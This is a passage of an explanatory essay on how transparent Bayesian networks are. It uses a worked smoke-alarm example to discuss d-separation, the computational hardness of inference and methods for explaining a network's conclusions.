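# Were explicit probabilistic models transparent? Bayesian networks and the case for readable AI world models

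## What is an explicit probabilistic model, and what was claimed for it?

A Bayesian network is a diagram with probabilities attached, used to record uncertain knowledge and draw conclusions from it. Each node stands for a variable, such as a disease, a symptom or the state of a machine part, and each arrow marks a direct dependence of one variable on another. Given observations of some variables, a program can calculate the probabilities of the others' possible values. In their handbook article *Bayesian Networks*, Judea Pearl and Stuart Russell trace this family of models to the geneticist Sewall Wright and report that in AI the networks replaced earlier rule-based schemes for reasoning under uncertainty.

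An explicit probabilistic model is one whose variables, dependencies and probabilities are written down where a person can inspect them. Bayesian networks are one kind, and their nodes, as Pearl and Russell point out, correspond to propositions of interest. A neural network is not explicit in this sense just because anyone with its file can print all its weights, since a single weight seldom stands for anything a person could name.

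Researchers have called such networks "transparent" since the 1980s. Some AI safety proposals now rely on a similar property, because under them engineers would check powerful systems against an explicit probabilistic model of the world. Builders of rival systems objected early on that probabilistic conclusions were hard or impossible to explain to the people who had to act on them.

### Fire, steam and a smoke alarm

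Fire sets off a smoke alarm outside a bathroom, and steam from the shower fairly often does too. A Bayesian network can represent this with three variables, Fire, Steam and Alarm, each either true or false. One arrow runs from Fire to Alarm and another from Steam to Alarm, which makes Fire and Steam the "parents" of Alarm. No arrow joins Fire and Steam, which records the assumption that they occur independently. In any Bayesian network, following the arrows can never lead back to the starting variable.

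Each variable also needs a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Fire and Steam have no parents, so each needs only one number, say 0.01 for fire and 0.10 for steam on a given evening. Alarm has two parents, so its table has four entries. The alarm rings with probability 0.98 given both fire and steam, 0.95 given fire only, 0.50 given steam only and 0.01 given neither.

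Those six numbers fix the probability of every possible state of affairs. The general rule, as Lacave and Díez, in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, set it out, multiplies together one term for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

For the alarm this comes to P(Fire) × P(Steam) × P(Alarm | Fire, Steam). The alarm can ring in four circumstances:

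| Fire | Steam | Probability of this combination | Probability that the alarm rings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.00098 |
| yes | no | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 | 0.95 | 0.00855 |
| no | yes | 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099 | 0.50 | 0.04950 |
| no | no | 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891 | 0.01 | 0.00891 |

The products add up to 0.06794, so the alarm rings on about 6.8% of evenings. The two rows with a fire contribute 0.00953 of that. Dividing 0.00953 by 0.06794 gives the posterior probability of fire, which is its probability given the observed evidence. The ringing alarm has raised it from 1% to about 14.0%. By the same method, the probability of steam rises from 10% to about 74.3%.

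Now someone finds the bathroom full of steam. Only the two rows with steam remain possible, and the posterior of fire becomes 0.00098 / (0.00098 + 0.04950), or about 1.9%. This fall in one cause's probability when another cause of the same effect is confirmed is called explaining away. If the bathroom had been dry, the probability of fire would have risen to about 49%. Fire and steam were independent before the alarm rang, but once it has rung, learning about one changes the probability of the other. None of these posteriors appears in the tables.

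With three yes-or-no variables, a network saves almost nothing, because a full list of their joint states has only eight entries. With thirty, the full list has more than a billion entries, while a network in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 240 numbers. Pearl (1986) argued in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* that people make conditional judgments about two things quickly and reliably but hesitate over the joint probability of many. He added that they find it easier still to judge whether one thing depends on another at all. Building a network requires these easier kinds of judgment.

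### What physicians wanted from expert systems

The argument over transparency began with expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that gave advice in a specialist field. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on infections, stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules that led from evidence to hypotheses. According to Lacave and Díez, it was the first AI program able to explain its reasoning. Users could ask how MYCIN had reached a conclusion, and it displayed the rules it had applied. They could also ask why it was requesting more information, and it displayed the rule it was trying to use.

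Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians, the intended users of medical computer consultants, to rate fifteen statements about what such systems should be able to do, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The statement that the systems should be able to explain their diagnostic and treatment decisions ranked first, with a mean of 1.42. Portability and flexibility of access ranked second, at 1.14, and the statement that a system should never make an incorrect diagnosis ranked fourteenth, at −0.45. Of the physicians, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated doctors, 41% of whom replied.

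The questionnaire does not show that these doctors valued explanation above accuracy. Both of its statements about accuracy were about perfect accuracy, and Teach and Shortliffe took the low ratings for these statements to mean that physicians would accept a system as good as a human expert. The questionnaire did not measure how much ordinary accuracy mattered to them. The physicians also rated the idea of a system, without working with explained and unexplained systems side by side, so their answers do not establish that explanations would have changed what they did.

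The non-physicians on the course also ranked explanation first, and the order of the demands did not change among the participants who answered again afterwards. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect markedly different results from a nationwide survey of physicians, though they conceded in a note that they could not generalize with certainty from physicians around one medical center. Later writers have been less careful. Lacave and Díez, for example, describe this survey of opinion as an experiment which showed that physicians are very reluctant to accept advice from a machine when they do not understand how it was obtained.

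If a system had to explain its reasoning to be used in the clinic, rule-based systems seemed to have the advantage. In their 1992 conference paper *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, Suermondt and Cooper report that developers of symbolic systems had often called probabilistic reasoning "difficult, if not impossible" to explain. They cite Randall Davis (1982) and William Clancey (1983) for this view.

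The alarm example illustrates the worry. A rule-based program can display a rule such as "if the alarm rings, suspect fire", which a person could offer as a reason. The network's 14.0% comes from adding four products and dividing, and nobody would offer one of those products as a reason. With thirty variables, the same sum could in principle have hundreds of millions of terms. The criticism also extended beyond probability. Strat and Lowrance (1989), in *Explaining Evidential Analyses*, saw a "basic difficulty" in generating explanations wherever expert systems reason with numeric measures of uncertainty, although their own work dealt with belief functions, an alternative to ordinary probabilities.

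### The case for networks

Pearl's 1986 paper directly answers this kind of objection. He proposed treating each node as a small processor that exchanges messages only with its neighbors in the diagram, so that every step of the calculation involves variables whose connection a person already understands. He wrote that this makes belief revision "transparent", so people can attach a meaning to each intermediate step and gain confidence in the final result. A program could also trace the active pathways and put them into words.

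The claim is plausible for the alarm network. When the alarm rings, the message that reaches Fire consists of two numbers, 0.953 and 0.059, the probabilities of a ringing alarm with and without a fire. Ringing is about sixteen times as probable if there is a fire. Once steam is confirmed, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.50, a ratio of about two. We can therefore explain the drop in the probability of fire from 14.0% to 1.9% briefly in words, by saying that a ringing alarm is weak evidence of fire in a steamy house.

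Pearl (1987), in *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs*, repeated the claim for the related task of finding the single combination of hypotheses that best accounts for the evidence. In both papers, though, the simple message-passing scheme is exact only where no more than one path connects any two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Many networks break that condition, including Pearl and Russell's five-variable teaching example, in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a lawn sprinkler, and both of these wet the pavement. Exact methods for such networks exist, but the widely used join-tree method, as Pearl and Russell note, does not pass its messages along the original diagram, so Pearl's argument from familiar pathways is much weaker there.

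Pearl also argued for pointing arrows from cause to effect, as his networks normally do, whereas MYCIN's rules pointed from symptom to disease, following the direction of inference. He held that people assess causal statements more reliably, partly because those statements describe stable local facts. The chance that an alarm rings in a fire depends mostly on the alarm, while the chance of fire given a ringing alarm also depends on how often buildings burn. If the probability of fire doubles to 0.02, the builder of the network changes only that number, and the posterior after the alarm rises from 14.0% to about 24.8%. Whoever wrote the rule "alarm, therefore fire, 14%" would have to notice that it was out of date.

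By 1988 the case had become a research program. Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), which became the field's standard account, presented probability as "a language for reasoning with partial belief". In *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Breese and Henrion (1988) surveyed what decision theory, which combines probabilities with the values of outcomes, could offer builders of expert systems. They included explanation among the problems it might help solve.

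The medical informatics group at Stanford, to which Suermondt belonged, particularly emphasized soundness. He and Cooper argued that conclusions from a belief network (another name for a Bayesian network) have a strong theoretical foundation because the reasoning is consistent with probability theory, unlike the heuristic methods of other systems. They had a point, since Lacave and Díez record that MYCIN's way of combining uncertain rules turned out to be inconsistent and could lead to wrong results. But soundness guarantees only that the posterior follows from the tables, not that the tables are right or that a physician can see how the posterior was reached. Suermondt and Cooper themselves suggested only that soundness "may ultimately affect" users' confidence.

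Pearl and Russell later made the boldest claim in their article, writing that perhaps the most important aspect of Bayesian networks is that they are "direct representations of the world, not of reasoning processes". The arrows stand for real causal connections, and reasoning can run along them in any direction, from fire to alarm or from alarm to fire. Explaining away therefore needs no special provision, whereas they said it is especially difficult to model naturally in rule-based systems and neural networks. A direct representation can still be wrong, and the claim holds only if the builder drew the arrows as causes. Pearl and Russell themselves note that a network with an arrow from smoke to fire can represent the same probabilities as one with an arrow from fire to smoke.

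Supporters of Bayesian networks acknowledged that the networks' reasoning was still difficult to explain. In their 1990 conference paper *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, Henrion and Druzdzel called comprehensible explanations a prerequisite for wider acceptance of Bayesian methods. Charniak (1991) wrote that the techniques had not spread much beyond the researchers responsible for them, probably because they were "not that easy to understand". Lacave and Díez (2002) wrote that networks have a clear interpretation, but that their inference is harder to explain than that of systems built to imitate human reasoning.

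Bayesian networks have nevertheless kept their reputation for transparency. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021) attribute part of the interest in Bayesian networks in medicine to their "apparent transparency and interpretability", citing a 2020 survey of explainable AI by Arrieta and colleagues. In the next sentence, they concede that explaining the networks' inference is widely recognized as difficult.

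### Four questions in one word

Davis and Clancey were concerned with how a program reaches a result, while Pearl and Russell were describing what a diagram represents, so the two camps were to some extent discussing different things. Pearl's 1986 paper alone uses "transparent" or "transparency" in three senses. It credits a complete table of joint probabilities with "transparency" because inconsistencies in it are easy to detect, describes an independence as "graphically transparent" when the diagram displays it, and calls the updating of beliefs "transparent" because its steps make sense to people.

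We can ask four separate questions about a model: can a person read it, follow a result, find an error, and trust that it matches the world? The alarm network is easy to read. Anyone who knows the notation can list its variables, look up its six numbers and see that there is no arrow between Fire and Steam. Following a result is harder. Even after studying every entry, a reader has to do the calculation, or rely on someone else's account of it, to know that learning that there is steam cuts the probability of fire from 14.0% to 1.9%.

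Finding an error is harder still. Suppose someone filling in the tables entered 0.05 instead of 0.50 for the probability that steam alone sets off the alarm. The network is still legible and obeys every law of probability, but it now gives a probability of fire of about 41% when the alarm rings. Someone who knows how alarms behave near bathrooms might catch the mistake, but only if they look at that entry and have a reason to doubt it.

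A network with no typing errors may still describe the house badly. If the kitchen is next door and burnt toast sets off the alarm every week, then 0.01 is far too low a probability for an alarm without fire or steam. A reader can see that the network has no variable for toast, but learning how much this matters requires counting real alarms and finding out what caused them.

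## What can a reader see in a Bayesian network?

Whether a network as easy to read as the alarm example is transparent depends on the definition of transparency. Later writers have defined the term more carefully than the two camps of the 1980s did.

### Six meanings of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguished three notions of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take in all of it at once, or at least work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that trains the model, for instance whether we can prove that the procedure will settle on a single solution.

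The alarm network is easy to simulate. Working out the probability of fire from a ringing alarm takes eight multiplications, three additions, two subtractions and a division, which can be done with a pencil in a few minutes. Its parameters are also decomposable, because we could ask an alarm engineer about each of the six numbers. The intermediate products, such as 0.00855, are less intuitive. Algorithmic transparency does not apply, since nobody trained this network. If the builder had counted events over several years of evenings and entered the frequencies, that procedure would have been transparent, though this would not necessarily be true of algorithms that also find the arrows.

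Lipton denied that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, because large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Size can also make a Bayesian network less transparent. One with thirty variables and 240 numbers can be just as decomposable as the alarm network, but hardly anyone could simulate it.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency for programs as they run. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the program as a whole carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realizes that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and the input data. She argued that a system can have any one of these without the others.

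A Bayesian network offers a good deal of functional transparency. Any correct program for exact inference must return 14.0% when the alarm rings, because the multiplication rule and the tables fix the answer. But the printed network contains nothing about the code. Two programs can load the same file and compute the posterior by different methods, and a bug in one of them would not show in the tables. Creel describes a case in cosmology where scientists compared two standard software packages and found coding errors that the field had missed.

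For run transparency, a reader also needs a log of the evidence entered into the network. Suppose the household has a steam sensor that loses power, and the software records "no steam" instead of "unknown". The program then reports a 49% probability of fire rather than 14.0%. The tables and the code are both correct, so only that evening's log would expose the mistake.

### Reading independence from the arrows

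The most distinctive thing a reader can see in a Bayesian network is which variables have no bearing on each other. The rule for reading this from the diagram is called d-separation. To show how it works, we can add two variables to the example. A neighbor phones with probability 0.80 if the alarm rings and 0.05 if it does not, and the bathroom mirror fogs up with probability 0.90 if there is steam and 0.02 otherwise. The diagram is now:

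Fire → Alarm ← Steam → Mirror, with a further arrow Alarm → Call

Fire affects the neighbor's call only through the alarm, so the three variables form a chain. With nothing else known, a call raises the probability of fire from 1% to about 7.6%. Once we know the alarm is ringing, the probability is 14.0% whether or not the neighbor calls, because observing the middle variable of a chain blocks the path between the other two.

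**A common cause.** Steam affects both the mirror and the alarm. A fogged mirror raises the probability of a ringing alarm from 6.8% to about 42%, because the fog makes steam likely. If we already know there is steam, the probability of ringing is about 50% whether or not the mirror is fogged, because observing a common cause also blocks the path.

**A common effect.** Fire and Steam both cause Alarm, which reverses the rule. The path between them is blocked until someone observes the alarm, and explaining away then becomes possible. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) uses a medical network in which tuberculosis and lung cancer are related in the same way. Observing something further downstream, such as the neighbor's call, also opens the path. When the call is the only evidence, learning that there is steam lowers the probability of fire from 7.6% to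 1.8%.

We apply these rules at each variable along a longer path. The path from Fire to Mirror runs through Alarm, a common effect, and then through Steam, a common cause. With nothing observed, Alarm blocks the path, so a fogged mirror is no evidence about fire. If the alarm rings, the path opens, and a fogged mirror lowers the probability of fire from 14.0% to about 2.3%. If we then confirm the steam, the path closes again, and the probability of fire is 1.9% whatever the mirror looks like. Two variables are d-separated if the observations block every path between them, where a path can follow arrows in either direction.

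D-separation is useful because it requires no arithmetic. The independences it finds hold whatever the numbers in the probability tables, so a reader can check them against what they know before anyone has estimated a probability. However, variables that are not d-separated may still be independent. Even an arrow between two variables doesn't guarantee a dependence, since the rows of the table may be identical.

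The independences also do not determine which way the arrows point. Reversing the arrow between Fire and Alarm would turn the chain into a common cause, but Fire and Call would still be independent given Alarm. In the lecture slides *Surfing the waves of explanation*, Renooij calls the graph "intuitive (?)" and warns readers about the causal interpretation it suggests. Most people also have to learn the common-effect rule, which is not obvious from the arrows.

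### Why the 14.0% stands in no table

The posterior probability of fire depends on all six numbers of the original network, but much more on some than on others. Halving the probability that the alarm rings given both fire and steam, from 0.98 to 0.49, lowers the posterior only from 14.0% to 13.4%. Halving the probability for steam alone, from 0.50 to 0.25, raises the posterior to about 22%. A reader can't tell from the table that the second entry matters more. Builders can find such entries by sensitivity analysis, which Derks and de Waal describe as systematically changing the probabilities and watching the output, but this requires running the model many times rather than just reading it.

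There are also many posteriors to check. Each variable can be true, false or unobserved, so even the three-variable network allows 27 patterns of evidence. With thirty variables, there are about 206 trillion. The tables determine the posteriors for every pattern, but a reader who checked a thousand patterns would have seen very little of the model's behavior. Creel makes this objection to Lipton's definition of simulatability. She argues that tracing one input to its output does not make a whole model transparent, and that a person needs to know how the parts relate.

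Computers can do far more of this arithmetic than people, but they also face a limit. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network could also be used to solve a large family of other difficult problems quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* states that the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network if the network can have any structure and any set of its variables can serve as evidence.

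Tables that are easy to read one at a time can combine into a network whose probabilities are hard to work out. One example comes from a logic puzzle in which we have to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". We can turn the puzzle into a network with a coin flip for each letter, a node for each condition, and further nodes that record whether every condition so far holds. Apart from the coin flips, the tables contain only zeros and ones, and a reader could check each one in seconds. But the last node has a probability above zero of being true only if the puzzle has a solution, and a reader could check every table in a network with sixty letters and still not know whether a solution exists.

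*Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves a similar result for finding the most probable assignment of values to the variables. The result holds even when the size of the network's description grows only in proportion to the number of variables, so writing a network compactly does not remove the problem.

Cooper's result concerns the worst case, and many networks are far from it. For the standard join-tree method, the amount of computation depends on the network's width, which is one less than the number of variables in the largest group the method has to handle together. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) lists one network with 168 variables and an estimated width of 7, and another with 54 variables and an estimated width of 14. If all the variables were yes-or-no, the largest group would have 256 joint states in the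 first network and 32,768 in the second, although the first has about three times as many variables.

Cooper's result does not measure human understanding. An ordinary neural network produces its output with a fixed and fairly predictable amount of arithmetic, so judged only by the amount of computation, it would often look more transparent than a Bayesian network. But the result does imply that there is no general shortcut for reading posteriors off the tables, unless all those other problems are easy too. Skill and good diagrams may help with particular networks, but they cannot remove the need to calculate.

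### Turning a network into a decision diagram

Users often need only a decision. Suppose the household phones the fire brigade whenever the probability of fire reaches 10%, and always knows whether the alarm is ringing and whether there is steam. Only one of the four possible situations reaches that threshold, so the network reduces to a rule that anyone can follow, which is to phone if the alarm is ringing and there is no steam.

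*Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) gives an algorithm for this kind of conversion for naive Bayes classifiers, which are networks whose only arrows run from one class variable to all the features. The algorithm produces an ordered decision diagram that always gives the same answer as the network. The diagram is a flow chart that tests the features in a fixed order and ends in yes or no, and different routes can merge when the rest of the decision is the same.

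Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, extended the method to certain tree-shaped networks. One of their examples is an invented university that decides on applicants from four facts: work experience, a first application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. The network has nine probabilities and admits anyone whose probability of admission is at least 50%. Working through all sixteen possible applicants shows that three combinations are each sufficient for a place:

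- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and a passed exam
- a first application, a passed exam and good grades

A reader who inspected the nine probabilities could see that each of these facts counts in an applicant's favor, but would have to calculate to find out that experience and good grades are enough even for an applicant who failed the exam. The conversion also makes some general properties easy to test, such as whether gaining a qualification could ever turn an acceptance into a rejection. Shih and colleagues note that this is hard to decide for Bayesian network classifiers in general, but takes a reasonable amount of time once a diagram exists.

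The conversion discards the probabilities, so an applicant with a probability of 56% and one with 99.7% both come out as "yes". Each diagram also works for only one target, one set of features and one threshold. If the probability of fire in the household's building rose above about 5.4%, a ringing alarm would justify a call even with steam, and the household would need a new diagram.

Size is the more serious problem. Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier to infer the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. The classifier needs 33 probabilities, one for the share of Republicans and two for each vote, but its diagram has 630 nodes. A reader can easily classify one member by following at most 16 nodes, but would struggle to survey the whole diagram. Lipton had observed that the size of a decision tree can grow much faster than the length of the path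 from its root to a conclusion, and these diagrams have the same property.

For yes-or-no features, the worst-case number of nodes grows roughly as 2^(n/2) for naive Bayes classifiers and 2^(3n/4) for tree-shaped ones, where n is the number of features. With 40 features, these limits are about a million and a billion nodes. Shih and colleagues also proved that the conversion is NP-hard even for naive Bayes.

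Later work has made the method much more practical. Zhang and Darwiche compile networks of any structure into logical circuits, which serve the same purpose as decision diagrams. On 554 test problems drawn from five networks, with a four-hour limit on each, their program finished 492 and the previous best finished 166. In a network with 223 variables, they used 22 as features and compiled circuits for four targets. The circuits had between 5 and 2,894 nodes, although the features can combine in more than four million ways. A reader could take in the smallest circuit at a glance, but not the largest. The worst-case size is still exponential in the number of features.

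Accepting an approximation can limit the diagram's size. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) shows that diagrams of manageable size can approximate classifiers whose networks are close enough to a tree in structure. But the approximate diagram may disagree with the network, so anyone who checks the diagram instead of the network needs to know how often and where they disagree.

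### Comparison with other models

A fair comparison needs models of similar size that do the same job. The 16 votes allow such a comparison. The sizes below are calculated for the simplest form of each model.

| Model | Size | What one part means | Working out one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes network | 33 probabilities | How often one party votes yes on one issue | Multiply 17 numbers for each party and compare |
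| Linear model | 17 weights | How far one vote moves the score, given the other votes | Add up to 17 numbers |
| Decision tree | 16 tests and 17 end points | Which vote to look at next | Answer at most 16 questions |
| Neural network with two hidden units | 37 weights | Usually nothing that a person could name | Calculate two weighted sums, then a third |

A single result is easiest to follow in the tree, and about as easy to follow in the naive Bayes network as in the linear model. Taking logarithms turns naive Bayes into a linear model, in which each vote adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The overall behavior of a linear model is therefore hard to see too. The NP-hardness proof by Shih and colleagues uses a classifier whose weights anyone could read, but deciding whether some combination of its features balances exactly amounts to a known hard problem.

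A single number is easier to check in the network than in a linear model. A reader can compare the probability that a Republican votes yes on a given bill with a count, whichever other votes the model includes. A linear weight depends on which other variables are in the model. Lipton gives the example of vaccination and flu risk, where the association may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

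A tree built to infer party from votes can do only that, while the network can also predict a vote from the party or work with half the votes missing. Trees are easier to work through by hand but lose this advantage as they deepen, so *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits their depth to keep them simulatable.

For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 online participants to work out by hand what a decision tree, a logistic regression (a kind of linear model) or a small neural network would output, and then how the output would change if the input changed slightly. Participants were less accurate when the calculation took more operations. The results also fitted the common belief that trees and logistic regressions are easier to follow than neural networks.

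The experiment did not include Bayesian networks. The alarm calculation takes 14 operations, close to the 17 needed for the shorter of two paths through an example tree from Slack and colleagues. But their count includes simple comparisons and lookups, which are much easier than multiplying small decimals, so the counts are not enough to predict how well people would do the alarm calculation.

A person can carry out a model's steps without understanding them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats Lipton's notions as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. Small neural networks are a counterexample because, as Creel points out, a person can trace every unit of one and still not know why it classified an image correctly.

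Complexity theory partly supports the usual ranking. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) finds that most of the explanation tasks it studies are easier to compute for linear models than for multilayer neural networks, and that all of them are easier for a class of diagrams that includes decision trees. A naive Bayes classifier has a linear form, so it should share the linear models' advantage, but a general Bayesian network need not.

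Zhang and Darwiche note that researchers have applied the same approach to random forests and to neural networks with binary values, so compilation does not set Bayesian networks apart either. The clearest advantage of a Bayesian network over a neural network of the same size is that each of its numbers is a claim that a specialist could dispute, as long as the variables mean what their names suggest.

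## How can a network's conclusion be explained?

The alarm network contains no written explanation of why the probability of fire falls from 14.0% to 1.9% when someone finds steam. Researchers have been writing programs to produce such explanations since the 1980s. Lacave and Díez sorted the programs by whether they explain the observed evidence, the contents of the model or the reasoning behind a result. Derks and de Waal later added a class for explaining decisions.

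A household with a ringing alarm might want any of these explanations, and a good explanation of one kind may be useless to someone who wants another. Its members might ask what set the alarm off (the evidence), what assumptions about alarms the network contains (the model), why the probability of fire is only 1.9% (the reasoning), or whether to phone now or check the bathroom first (a decision).

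### Describing the model

The simplest programs describe the network itself. Elvira, a program developed at several Spanish universities, colors an arrow as positive if a higher value of the parent makes higher values of the child more likely, whatever the states of the other parents. Both arrows into Alarm would be positive. Steam raises the probability that the alarm rings from 0.95 to 0.98 if there is a fire and from 0.01 to 0.50 if there is none, but the arrow's color doesn't show this difference.

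Henrion and Druzdzel wrote a prototype, QIQ, that turns tables into sentences such as "Cat commonly (p=0.8) causes allergy." It can include the number because people differ in how they use such words. Nuclear safety engineers, for instance, mean something quite different by "uncommon" than physicians do. Changes in probability are also hard to put into words. One early rule used "a great deal more likely" whenever a probability rose at least fivefold, which would include the rise from 1% to 14.0% in the alarm example. Elsaesser and Henrion then found in an experiment that people choose such phrases more by the difference between two probabilities than by their ratio, and the difference here is only 13 percentage points.

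These descriptions help people who build or study a network. For example, Lacave and Díez report that Elvira's displays helped to debug HEPAR-II, a medical network. But a description of the model does not change with the evidence, so it cannot explain a particular posterior.

### Explaining the evidence

In everyday speech, explaining a ringing alarm means saying what set it off. In a network, the most probable explanation is the set of values for all the unobserved variables that has the highest probability given the evidence. If the evidence is that the alarm is ringing, the most probable explanation is that there is steam and no fire, which has a probability of 72.9%.

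The method of finding the most probable explanation assigns a value to every variable, relevant or not. Derks and de Waal applied it to Asia, a small teaching network about lung disease. For a patient who is short of breath, the explanation was that the patient smokes and has bronchitis, but it also included values for a recent trip to Asia and an X-ray.

The result can also depend on how finely the builder divides a variable. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2011) gives the example of a Mr. Smith, who usually goes hiking on vacation if he is healthy and stays at home if he is not. The evidence to be explained is that he survived his vacation. If the network has a single state for hiking, the most probable explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking, which has a joint probability of 0.713 with his survival. If the builder lists 100 equally likely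 trails instead, each trail gets only about 0.007, and the most probable explanation becomes that he was ill and stayed at home, at 0.144.

Yuan and colleagues proposed the most relevant explanation, which may leave variables out. It is the full or partial assignment with the highest generalized Bayes factor:

generalized Bayes factor = odds of the explanation after the evidence / odds before the evidence

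For Mr. Smith, the winner is "healthy" in both versions of the network, with a factor of about 1.34. For the ringing alarm, some of the candidates are:

| Candidate explanation | Probability given the alarm | Generalized Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | 74.3% | 26.0 |
| Steam and no fire | 72.9% | 24.4 |
| Fire | 14.0% | 16.2 |
| Fire and no steam | 12.6% | 15.9 |
| No fire | 86.0% | 0.06 |

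"No fire" is the most probable statement in the table, but it doesn't explain the alarm, since the alarm has made it less likely. The most relevant explanation is just steam, which is a sensible answer to what set off the alarm. But neither method would mention the 14% probability of fire, even though the alarm is there to detect fire. Henrion and Druzdzel noticed the same problem in medicine, where an unlikely course of events that ends in death may deserve mention more than a likelier one with milder consequences.

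### Explaining a decision

Derks and de Waal's fourth class includes the same-decision probability, which is the probability that a user would make the same decision after learning the values of some unobserved variables.

Suppose again that the household phones the fire brigade when the probability of fire reaches 10%. The alarm is ringing and nobody has looked in the bathroom, so the probability is 14.0% and the household would phone. If someone looks, there is a 74.3% chance they will find steam, which would lower the probability of fire to 1.9% and make the call unnecessary. There is a 25.7% chance they will find none, which would raise it to 49%. The same-decision probability is therefore only 25.7%, so it makes sense to look first if that takes just a few seconds.

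In Derks and de Waal's example, a doctor must decide whether a patient with tuberculosis or cancer is a smoker. The same-decision probability is 83.88%, so further information would probably not change the decision. This probability measures how firm the decision is, but it doesn't explain how the network arrived at the posterior.

### How much did each finding count?

A user who wants to know why the posterior is 1.9% may start by asking which findings mattered. Gregory Cooper's medical program NESTOR (1984) let users compare two diagnoses and see how each finding changed their relative probability. In PATHFINDER (1991), David Heckerman used bars to show the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of a finding under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. David Madigan and colleagues later listed such weights in an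 "evidence balance sheet" that shows how much each finding counts for or against a hypothesis.

The balance sheet is attractive because likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up like entries in an account. But each ratio has to take account of the findings already entered. For the alarm network, the ratios for fire against no fire are:

| Order of entry | First ratio | Second ratio | Product |
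|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, then steam | 16.15 (alarm) | 0.1213 (steam) | 1.96 |
| Steam, then alarm | 1.00 (steam) | 1.96 (alarm) | 1.96 |

Both orders take the probability of fire from 1% to 1.9%. When the alarm is entered first, it is strong evidence for fire and the steam is strong evidence against it. When the steam is entered first, it is irrelevant and the alarm is weak evidence for fire. Both balance sheets are correct, so there is no single answer to how much the steam counted. Lacave and Díez note that in Madigan's method, the importance of each finding depends on the order in which the user enters the evidence.

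This problem does not arise when we use the same network to infer whether there is steam. A ringing alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 26 and a fogged mirror has one of 45, whichever we consider first, because the alarm and the mirror are independent once we know whether there is steam. In a naive Bayes classifier, all the findings are independent given the class, so a balance sheet for the 16 congressional votes would be exact.

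Suermondt's program INSITE (1992) avoids the choice of order by leaving findings out. It measures how far the evidence e has moved the probabilities of a variable D by the cross-entropy, a sum over the possible values d of D:

Σ P(d | e) × log [P(d | e) / P(d)]

The program then tests how much is lost when it omits a finding or a group of findings. Omitting one finding from the full set measures what that finding adds when entered last. In the alarm example, the last-entry ratios are 0.12 for steam and 1.96 for the alarm. Multiplying them gives 0.24, which would suggest that the evidence made fire less likely, but the odds of fire nearly doubled. Omitting both findings together reveals the interaction, but twenty findings have more than a million possible groups.

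We could instead take the geometric average of each finding's ratio over all possible orders. The alarm then gets 5.6 and the steam gets 0.35, and the product is again 1.96. These averages divide up the total fairly, but they don't describe steps in the reasoning, because there is no order in which learning about the steam multiplies the odds of fire by 0.35.

### Explanations modeled on human reasoning

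The problem of order stems from a more general difficulty. A faithful explanation has to follow the probability calculus, in which the effect of one finding can depend on all the others, and people don't usually reason that way. Explanations that people find natural tend to give each finding a fixed role and leave out the interactions. Henrion and Druzdzel asked whether designers were "forced to choose between the unreliable and the inexplicable", and tried to avoid that choice by studying how people reason.

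In one study, participants thought aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing at a new acquaintance's house and may have a cold or a cat allergy. Harry notices small paw prints and later hears a small dog barking. Most participants easily worked out that the prints make a cold less likely and the barking makes it more likely again. They hardly used numbers. Some traced the effect of each clue from one event to the next, but more often they compared complete stories.

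Henrion and Druzdzel turned the first strategy into an algorithm called qualitative belief propagation, which replaces the probabilities with plus and minus signs and multiplies the signs along a path. Barking makes a dog more likely, so the first sign is a plus. A dog would explain the prints, which makes a cat less likely, so the second is a minus. A cat makes an allergy more likely, so the third is a plus. An allergy would explain the sneezing, which makes a cold less likely, so the fourth is a minus. The product of the four signs is a plus, so barking makes a cold more likely.

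The minus signs come from explaining away, and Henrion and Druzdzel worked out exactly when it occurs. If A and B are independent causes of an observed effect C, evidence for one lowers the probability of the other when

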